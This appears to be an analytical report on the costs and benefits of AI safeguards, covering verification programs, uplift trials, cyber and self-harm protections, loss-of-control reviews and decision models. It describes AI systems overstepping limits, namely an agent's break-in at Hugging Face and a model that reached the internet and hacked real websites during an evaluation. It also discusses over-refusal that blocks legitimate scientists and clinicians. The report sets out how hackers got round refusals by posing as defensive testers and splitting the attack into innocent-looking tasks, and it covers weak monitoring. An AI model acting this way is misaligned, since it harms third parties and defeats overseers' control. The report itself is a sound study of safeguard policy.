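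If a drug saves 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by 18 days would mean about 490 more deaths, and delaying it by 5.4 months would mean about 4,500. But most experimental drugs fail, and time saved in the laboratory may not bring approval closer if the program is then held up elsewhere. Anthropic says that many aspects of speeding up drug development depend more on "policy and operational bottlenecks" than on scientific ability.

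The loss to scientists may therefore be the largest of the three, but it is poorly documented. *RefusalBench* measured how often models refuse biology requests, and Anthropic has reported what its unrestricted models can do. Researchers still need to measure how much longer a project takes when the team has the fallback model instead of the stronger one.

In *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions on August 27, less than three weeks after saying that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. The subscriptions could still help biologists with code, writing and data, but they don't make up for being unable to use the strongest model for the work it blocks.

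### How people get verified

For security workers, verified access to Claude runs through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer |
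| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 people | None |

An application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant needs a paid account and describes the security work. An organization files one application for everybody.
2. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, though Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.
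3. Organizations confirm that they protect their own accounts, for instance by replacing their access keys at least every seven days. The higher tiers also require background checks on staff.
4. Red Team applicants provide evidence of their work. An established testing firm can use a professional accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these needs to have existed for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference.
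5. Anthropic decides, and consults the US government about Specialized Access. On some plans an administrator then has to switch the access on for the right people.

Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. The default for Mythos models is 30 days. Organizations already exempt for Fable or Mythos can stay exempt for internal work, so Õunapuu overstated the problem when he complained that applicants forfeit any exemption. His other objections, to handing over his passport and to needing permission to protect his own service, are still valid.

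Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work by mistake after an applicant is approved, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. The program doesn't change the safeguards on biology, so a hospital that needs help with both an intrusion and a toxin has to go through two programs.

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its access program for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities.

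OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions a less restricted version of the company's services. They must have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Its tiered program for security workers, described earlier, is separate.

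### Who can't get verified in time, or at all

An organization that applies for verified access after an attack starts may get its answer too late. Hugging Face analyzed its intrusion in hours, while the target response time for even the fastest tier is two days. Verified access therefore helps in an emergency only if defenders apply beforehand, just as Hugging Face recommends having an open model ready in advance. Larger security teams probably know this, but a small company may learn of the restriction only when a model refuses its request during an attack.

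Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, so they can't use the program to write exploits, however skilled they are. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told Begeek that asking an AI to exploit a bug can be a key step in checking that the bug is real and worth fixing. Anthropic's lowest tier does cover confirming vulnerabilities, but confirming a flaw is hard to separate from writing an exploit for it.

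Small businesses that hire a security firm face another layer of approval. A firm that already has access to the model must apply separately for each service in which it wants to use the model for clients. Even with approval, clients receive only the finished work and can't query the model themselves.

In biology, OpenAI's program is open only to researchers at selected institutions, so independent researchers can't use it. This requirement may exclude very few people who could safely do dangerous laboratory work, since that work usually needs an institution. The requirement is harder to justify for someone who only wants to analyze published data.

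Some of these exclusions are difficult to avoid because a developer needs something to check, and small firms and people early in their careers have less to show. Credentials are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a university post establishes that someone is a biologist but not what they are trying to make. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Verification can lower p for a group without bringing it to zero.

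### How much patients gain from AI

Fable 5's first biology filter could send a patient's question about lab results to a weaker model. Whether the patient was worse off depends on how much AI improves people's health, and two large studies suggest different answers.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them about possible mistakes. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya, and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. The share of patients who later said they felt better didn't differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI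 supplied the model and helped with the study, so it had an interest in a good result.

The other study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), tested ordinary people instead of clinicians. In this Oxford-led trial, 1,298 British adults read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home.

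Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models named one in about a third of cases or fewer, and were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's answer.

The results are compatible. In Kenya, a trained person supplied the information and judged the advice, which the tool offered without being asked. In the Oxford trial, members of the public had to ask the questions, supply the information and judge the advice on their own. Both studies used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

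Neither study measures how much people lose when an AI tool refuses a question, because both compare people who have the tool with people who don't. A patient whose question is refused can still use the tool for every other question, and may get a safer partial answer or a weaker model's reply to the refused one. To estimate the loss using the Kenyan result, we also need to know how often a safeguard would interfere and in which visits.

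Suppose clinicians make a diagnostic error in 25% of visits without the tool and 21% with it. A safeguard that blocks the tool in 1% of visits would then cause four more errors in every 10,000 visits, if the blocked visits are typical. They probably aren't, because visits involving overdoses, poisons or dangerous infections are more likely to trigger a safeguard. A mistake in one of those visits can be much more serious than a mistake about a sore throat.

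The Oxford trial doesn't establish that refusals do the public almost no harm, even though people did no better with full answers. Its participants were reading invented cases and had no symptoms of their own. The average effect can also be zero when some people gain a lot and the chatbot misleads others. The trial therefore can't show whether a safeguard would block the misleading answers or the helpful ones. It also didn't measure the harm that an answer might do to a vulnerable user.

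### Measuring the loss directly

A better study would give everyone the same AI model, vary only how strict its safeguards are, and measure the effect on people's work or health. For scientists, the month-long comparison of Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 proposed earlier would do this.

To study the effect on patients, researchers could return to clinics like Penda's. Randomizing only when the safeguard flags something would be much more efficient than randomly assigning whole visits to a strict or a loose safeguard, because the safeguard would rarely interfere and nearly all visits would be the same in both groups. After a flag, the clinician would get either the stronger model's full answer or the usual restricted one, and independent doctors would judge the treatment without knowing which answer the clinician had received.

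Suppose clinicians make errors in 30% of flagged visits when they get the restricted answer and 25% when they get the full one. Researchers would need about 1,250 flagged visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they randomized every visit instead, and the safeguard flagged only 1% of them, the difference between groups would shrink to 0.05 percentage points, and they would need more than 10 million visits in each group.

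Such a trial would be fairly safe for questions about drug doses and lab results, because trained clinicians would read the answers. But it couldn't measure what members of the public would gain. That would require a separate trial with people who had real symptoms and a nurse to catch dangerous advice.

Student security competitions already provide live systems, real attackers and a score. Organizers could randomly assign teams the same model with either strict or loose safeguards, then compare how long teams took to remove the intruders and how many services they kept running. The extra danger would be small because the teams would be using the model on practice systems. A third group, with strict safeguards and an open model as a backup, would show how much of the loss defenders can avoid by switching to the open model.

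## How much harm the safeguards prevent

A safeguard can only prevent harm that an AI model would have added to what people could do anyway. Estimating the harm it prevents in a year takes four numbers. N is the number of people who try to do something harmful, and u is how much an unrestricted model raises each person's chance of success, compared with other tools. The safeguard removes a share e of that increase, and L is the damage that each success does. The harm prevented is

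N × u × e × L.

Researchers have mostly studied u, the marginal risk of a single attempt. They have much less evidence on e and very little on N. A trial can therefore show that a model is dangerous without showing whether its safeguards help.

### Uplift trials in biology

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same tasks. One group can use AI and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. The uplift is the difference in their success. Without the internet-only group, researchers would credit the AI for things people could have looked up.

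*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and blocked AI tools for the other 76. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, with a type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

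Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though that difference could also be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

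The models in the trial had no safety classifiers switched on, so the result is about u, not e. If unrestricted models gave novices so little help, classifiers on those models could not have reduced that help by much. This is good evidence for critics who think the danger from amateurs was exaggerated in 2025.

The trial isn't strong evidence of no effect, though. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and asked no one to carry out the project from start to finish.

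### Why results from 2025 may not hold

For most of the trial, the best models participants could use were from the generation of OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Those models often got the details of one core task wrong, and novices couldn't spot the errors. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to check, and people have since had another year to learn how to use AI.

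Other obstacles may take longer to disappear. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching someone work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

Before the Active Site trial began, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Anyone who had predicted the trial's outcome from those scores would have guessed far too high.

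Novices also gain much more from AI when they work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that covered eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but did worse than the AI models working alone.

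Zhang and colleagues point out that novices got this help "despite existing model safeguards". That is some evidence on e, and it counts against the safeguards. But most of the problems were test questions, which a safeguard might reasonably allow, so the trial doesn't show that the same models would have helped with a real attack.

In their own trials, developers mostly ask participants for written plans. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, novices did somewhat better with AI, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Later that year, people with PhD-level training did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, which Anthropic reported alongside Claude Mythos Preview, biologists scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, but the evaluators didn't consider any plan fully workable.

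The results for experts matter more than the ratios suggest, because u is the difference between two chances of success, not their ratio. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.014%, and an expert's from 5% to 10%. The expert's gain is 1,250 times the novice's. Unless novices make at least 1,250 times as many attempts as experts, experts account for most of the added danger, and a classifier that stops only novices removes less than half of it. A laboratory trial with trained biologists would therefore be more useful than another with beginners, though it would also be riskier to run and publish.

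### From uplift to outbreaks

Using a trial to work out how much harm a safeguard prevents requires an estimate of how uplift changes the chance of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to make such an estimate for the Active Site trial. They predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

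That rise is smaller than the uplift itself, presumably because AI-assisted novices are only one group that could start an outbreak. The forecast also doesn't estimate how much harm safeguards prevent, because a world where novices get a fivefold uplift would differ in other ways, such as having more capable AI everywhere, and would presumably still have some safeguards.

It is hard to argue that nobody tries to misuse AI for biological weapons. In October 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company has strong biological safeguards because it saw "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has also seen and blocked possible attempts at misuse (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic has also cut off scientists for work that could support a weapons program.

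A blocked attempt is worth much less than a prevented attack. Suppose a company blocks 20 serious attempts, each of which had a 1% chance of success without AI. The blocks prevented 0.08 attacks on average if AI would have made success 1.4 times as likely, and 0.8 if it would have made success five times as likely. Both figures are far below 20, but even the lower one could justify a safeguard if an attack might kill many thousands of people.

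Anthropic has also accidentally tested going without part of its protection. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary written for security readers, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It then raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but to no higher than "low".

Critics could fairly ask how much the classifier reduced the risk if Anthropic rates the risk as low even when part of the classifier isn't working. The answer depends on how much traffic went unchecked and what people asked for. If Anthropic kept the records, it could run the repaired classifier over them and investigate the flagged accounts. That would be better evidence than a count of blocked requests, because the flagged users got their answers, and it may be possible to trace some of what they did next.

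### Hackers and the months before free models catch up

Attackers already use AI to break into computer systems. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told the model it was doing defensive testing and split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent.

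The model's refusal training failed here. Anthropic stopped the campaign later by banning the accounts after it noticed the pattern of activity. The ban may have protected some of the remaining targets, but nobody knows how many the hackers would have reached, or whether they carried on with another model. This kind of monitoring blocks few honest requests. Its main drawback for honest users is that the company has to store and examine their traffic, as in the dispute over Fable 5's 30-day storage rule.

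Some of the most serious incidents involved no malicious customer. One was an agent's break-in at Hugging Face, which a filter on customers' requests would not have prevented. Stopping such an agent takes better isolation during tests and closer monitoring inside the company.

Anthropic's main published assessment of danger also does little to justify its cyber filters. The company's August report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyber risks aren't among the core threats. He understands the argument that a cyberattack isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks the company has to deal with the danger in practice. The omission means there is no published estimate of the danger that Fable 5's cyber filter, with its unusually wide safety margin, is meant to guard against.

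Freely available models limit the benefit further, since a safeguard on a new ability works only until those models have the same ability. The protection may end sooner against attackers who steal a model or find a jailbreak, and later against those who can't set up a model of their own.

Even a short delay can help. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders get it six months before attackers have anything as good. The table gives the number of flaws left when the attackers catch up.

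| Share of remaining flaws that defenders fix each month | Flaws left after six months |
|---|---|
| 10% | 531 |
| 7% | 647 |
| 2% | 886 |

The delay removes almost half of the opportunities for attack when defenders repair flaws quickly, but about a ninth when they repair them slowly, as hospitals and small towns are likely to do. The middle row could describe the quick defenders after a filter starts refusing some of their requests. In that case, the filter leaves attackers 116 more flaws than the delay alone would, so looser rules for defenders make the delay more valuable.

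The defenders' advantage can also last longer than any single delay. If each new model reaches defenders six months early, attackers always have older tools than defenders, even though each ability eventually becomes freely available. The same head start may help less in biology, because building a vaccine factory or a system for screening DNA orders takes longer than fixing software.

### People in distress

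Everyday safeguards also try to keep users from harming themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) calculated that with more than 800 million weekly users, this was over a million people a week.

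OpenAI retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm now fell short of its policy 65% less often than in August. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new version followed the policy 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

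These are fairly good reasons to believe the model's behavior improved, although OpenAI set the policy, chose the tests and counted the results. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about what counted as a good answer. The company also cautions that the error rates come from deliberately hard cases and don't represent ordinary use.

The 65% figure is hard to convert into a number of people because OpenAI didn't say how often replies broke the policy before the improvement. Suppose 1.2 million people a week each get one reply that matters. The improvement would prevent 78,000 bad replies a week if 10% of those replies used to break the policy, but only 7,800 if 1% did.

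Neither number measures how many lives were saved. A reply can break the policy by omitting a helpline number or by encouraging someone to die, and both count equally toward the 65%. Nobody knows how often a better reply changes what a person does next. OpenAI also can't be sure who was in danger, because it says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of these rare conversations.

Safeguards could prevent many deaths without the effect being detectable. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical, around 72,000 of them would die this way each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A safeguard that prevented 1% of those deaths would save about 720 lives a year. To detect the drop from 72,000 to 71,280, the company would need to know which users had died, and even then ordinary variation could easily hide it.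 A safeguard that accidentally increased deaths by 1% would be just as hard to detect.

Lawsuits provide another kind of evidence. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his death. A case like this can make private conversations and internal documents public, and a trial could establish whether a chatbot contributed to one death. But a complaint is only an accusation, and a settlement usually leaves the cause undecided. Even a series of verdicts against the company couldn't show how often chatbots cause harm, because people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

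The safeguards had faults that average scores can miss. OpenAI acknowledged that its protections could break down in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day is more likely to run into the first problem than someone who asks a single question.

The company then addressed this with what it calls safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can use in a later conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's updates increased safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, the increase was 39%. Both figures again come from the company's own difficult test cases.

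The same announcement includes rare evidence of how much usefulness a safeguard removes. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with the summaries and those written without them. If that holds up, even a small benefit would make the summaries worthwhile, apart from the privacy objection to keeping notes on distressed people. Not all safeguards make an AI much less useful, and one that responds to the user's situation may do less damage than one that blocks a subject for everyone.

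### Loss of control

The danger that an AI might act against people on its own depends on whether it could do catastrophic harm if it tried, whether it would try, and whether anyone would stop it. There is no population of attackers to count when estimating this danger.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from the company's models was low as of July 2026. It first claims that the models probably couldn't carry out a harmful plan without leaving signs of it. It adds that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that the company's monitoring would probably catch much of the harm from any that exists.

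Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

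The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had similarly attributed the low risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 partly to what those models couldn't do.

Mowshowitz is harsher about the monitoring. He notes that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. He asks whether Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. A monitor that misses open misbehavior is unlikely to be good at catching hidden misbehavior, so it would be a weak defense for Anthropic to say that these models weren't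 hiding anything.

If the models couldn't have caused a catastrophe, the safeguards against loss of control can't have prevented much catastrophic harm so far. This gives critics of safeguards some support. A developer can't cite the absence of disaster as proof that its precautions work.

Defenders of safeguards can use the same finding, since models' abilities are changing faster than any other part of the argument. In an invented example, there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, a 10% chance that it would try, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss it, so the overall risk is 0.05%. If only the first number changes, rising to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, which is fifty times as high. A safeguard that was nearly worthless with the first model could become very valuable with the second, but only if someone gets it working in time.

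The margin appears to be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic now rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

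This evidence is of little use to either side in arguing about the filters that ordinary users encounter. Monitoring Anthropic's own agents, isolating tests and protecting the model's weights all happen inside the company, and none of them stops the model from answering a user's biology question. Critics of refusals therefore have little reason to oppose these measures, and wanting more of them is not an argument for a stricter chatbot.

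### Reports that outsiders could compare

Even when outside evaluators see a company's evidence, the public may not. METR's evaluators had unusually wide access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. That worry is sensible, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment.

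In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing companies' safety claims is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to pass such tests. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop standards by arguing over it.

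If AI developers reported misuse in the same way, with common definitions and the total amount of traffic, outsiders could at least see whether one company's rate differed from another's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a start, since it drew on a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the agents they use internally assessed over the same four weeks. METR's 2025 review had also recommended that Anthropic keep track of incidents.

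A low number of reported incidents could mean few attackers or a poor detector. One way to tell which is to run two different detectors on the same traffic, a method biologists use to count animals they can't all catch. Suppose the first detector finds 80 harmful requests and the second finds 60, including 48 of the first one's 80. The second detector therefore caught 60% of the requests the first one found. If it also catches 60% of all harmful requests, its 60 finds imply a total of about 100. Together the detectors found 92, so both missed about eight.

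This assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes. A skilled attacker may fool both, in which case the true number is higher. Companies could check by hiring testers to submit disguised harmful requests and counting how many each detector finds.

### Trials with the safeguards on and off

Incident reports can help estimate N, but measuring e requires an experiment. The Active Site trial compared unrestricted AI with no AI. A trial of a safeguard would also need one group using the model as released to the public and another using both that model and the best freely available one. Its results might look like this invented example.

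| What participants could use | Completed the task |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| Internet and the restricted model | 12% |
| Internet, the restricted model and a free model | 17% |
| Internet and the unrestricted model | 20% |

If we compare only the second and fourth groups, the safeguard seems to remove eight of the ten percentage points that AI adds. But an attacker who can download a free model loses only three points. A developer that tested only its own model would therefore greatly overestimate the protection.

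Such a trial would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 20%. That is more than twice as many as in the whole Active Site trial. To have the same chance of detecting the difference between 17% and 20%, it would need about 2,600 in each group. Measuring how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, would considerably reduce the number of people needed.

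A good classifier should allow harmless practice tasks, so in a trial that used them, the groups with and without safeguards would get the same help and the trial would find no effect. Researchers could avoid this by training a copy of the classifier to treat the practice subject as forbidden, with the same rules and an equally wide safety margin. Participants could then respond to refusals realistically, by rephrasing their questions or giving up, and nobody would learn anything dangerous.

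The harm that safeguards prevent is easier to measure in cybersecurity. The student competition trial proposed earlier would vary the safeguards only for the defenders, but organizers could also switch them on or off at random for the attackers. Comparing the damage across the four combinations would show how much the safeguards hinder each side in the same event.

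## Weighing everyday benefits against catastrophe

Even with good measurements of what safeguards prevent and what they block, people would have to decide how much everyday benefit to give up for a small cut in the chance of extinction. The simplest method is to compare expected values. Suppose releasing an AI medical tool would save 100,000 lives but add a small chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. By this method, the tool is worth releasing if the added chance is one in a million, an expected loss of 8,200 lives, but not if it is one in 10,000, an expected loss of 820,000 lives.

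This method treats 8,200 scattered deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as equally bad. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake and would prevent future generations from being born.

### The value of waiting

When a loss is final, it can be worth waiting for information even if going ahead looks worthwhile. In an invented example, successful AI is a gain of 10 units for humanity and extinction is a loss of 100. The risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. Launching now has an average risk of 8%, so its expected value is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 units.

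Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefit by one unit but reveal the true risk. Humanity would launch only if the risk turned out to be 1%, and that launch would be worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 100, or 7.91 units. There is a 50% chance of this, so waiting is worth about 4 units, more than three times as much as launching now. But if the year reveals nothing, waiting and then launching is worth only 0.28 units.

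In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares this kind of caution to buying a financial option. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, he says they should make some sacrifice now to keep the ability to prevent it later, though that sacrifice can be too large.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The death of a patient waiting for an AI-designed drug is irreversible too. The argument for waiting is that humanity can still launch next year, but can't undo a launch that kills everyone.

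### Jones's gamble

The value of the benefits also depends on how rich people already are. A raise that changes a poor family's life may hardly matter to a millionaire. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, includes this effect in a model of AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use, and asks how long people should run it.

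Let g be the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. In the model, people should keep going until

v = g / δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right side is 10. Running the AI is worthwhile at first, but v rises as people get richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

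How quickly v rises depends on the curvature of utility, or how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people are. They should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of killing everyone.

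If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is only 5, which is below 6, so people shouldn't run the AI at all. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", but they still show how a disagreement over one percentage point of risk can change the answer from running the AI for 40 years to never running it.

In a second version of the model, people face a single risk of extinction at the moment they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk they should accept.

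| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption justifies so little risk in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a year of life today is worth 6 by Jones's numbers, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 7. If the alternative were today's income forever, a jump to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

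This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of dying. He assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The model also discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, so the combined rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. That makes the future a third more valuable, which is enough by itself to justify a 25% risk of losing it.

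Much of the usefulness that safeguards remove is convenience and income, which can't justify much extinction risk if γ is 2 or more. That weakens the charge of safetyism, but the same argument makes a much weaker defense of a safeguard that holds back medicine, as a broad biology classifier can.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. His planner adds up everyone's well-being, and longer lives mean more people alive at any time, so a large gain in total well-being can make up for a large chance of human extinction. Someone who thinks humanity's survival matters in itself will reject that trade-off.

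Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research and the option of delaying until the risk is lower. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think the risk of extinction is worse. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he reported that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

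### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written papers that seem to support opposite sides. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he took into account everyone who might ever live and argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years.

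Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when

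(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom's 97% figure comes from a calculation that allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never, and he doesn't recommend a gamble at those odds. His later models add the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. It grows to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, but falls to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good. If extra years of life also bring diminishing returns, the best wait is 1.1 years.

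He expects safety research to go fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Where safety tests are available, he would replace a fixed launch date with a policy of launching earlier or later depending on the results. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

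Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favoring a rush, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent". A reader of the paper objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it worth working out what each view implies.

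The most useful response came from a reader who reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The model's case for haste is therefore fragile, because even fairly selfish people could accept a much longer wait.

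### What a year's delay has to achieve

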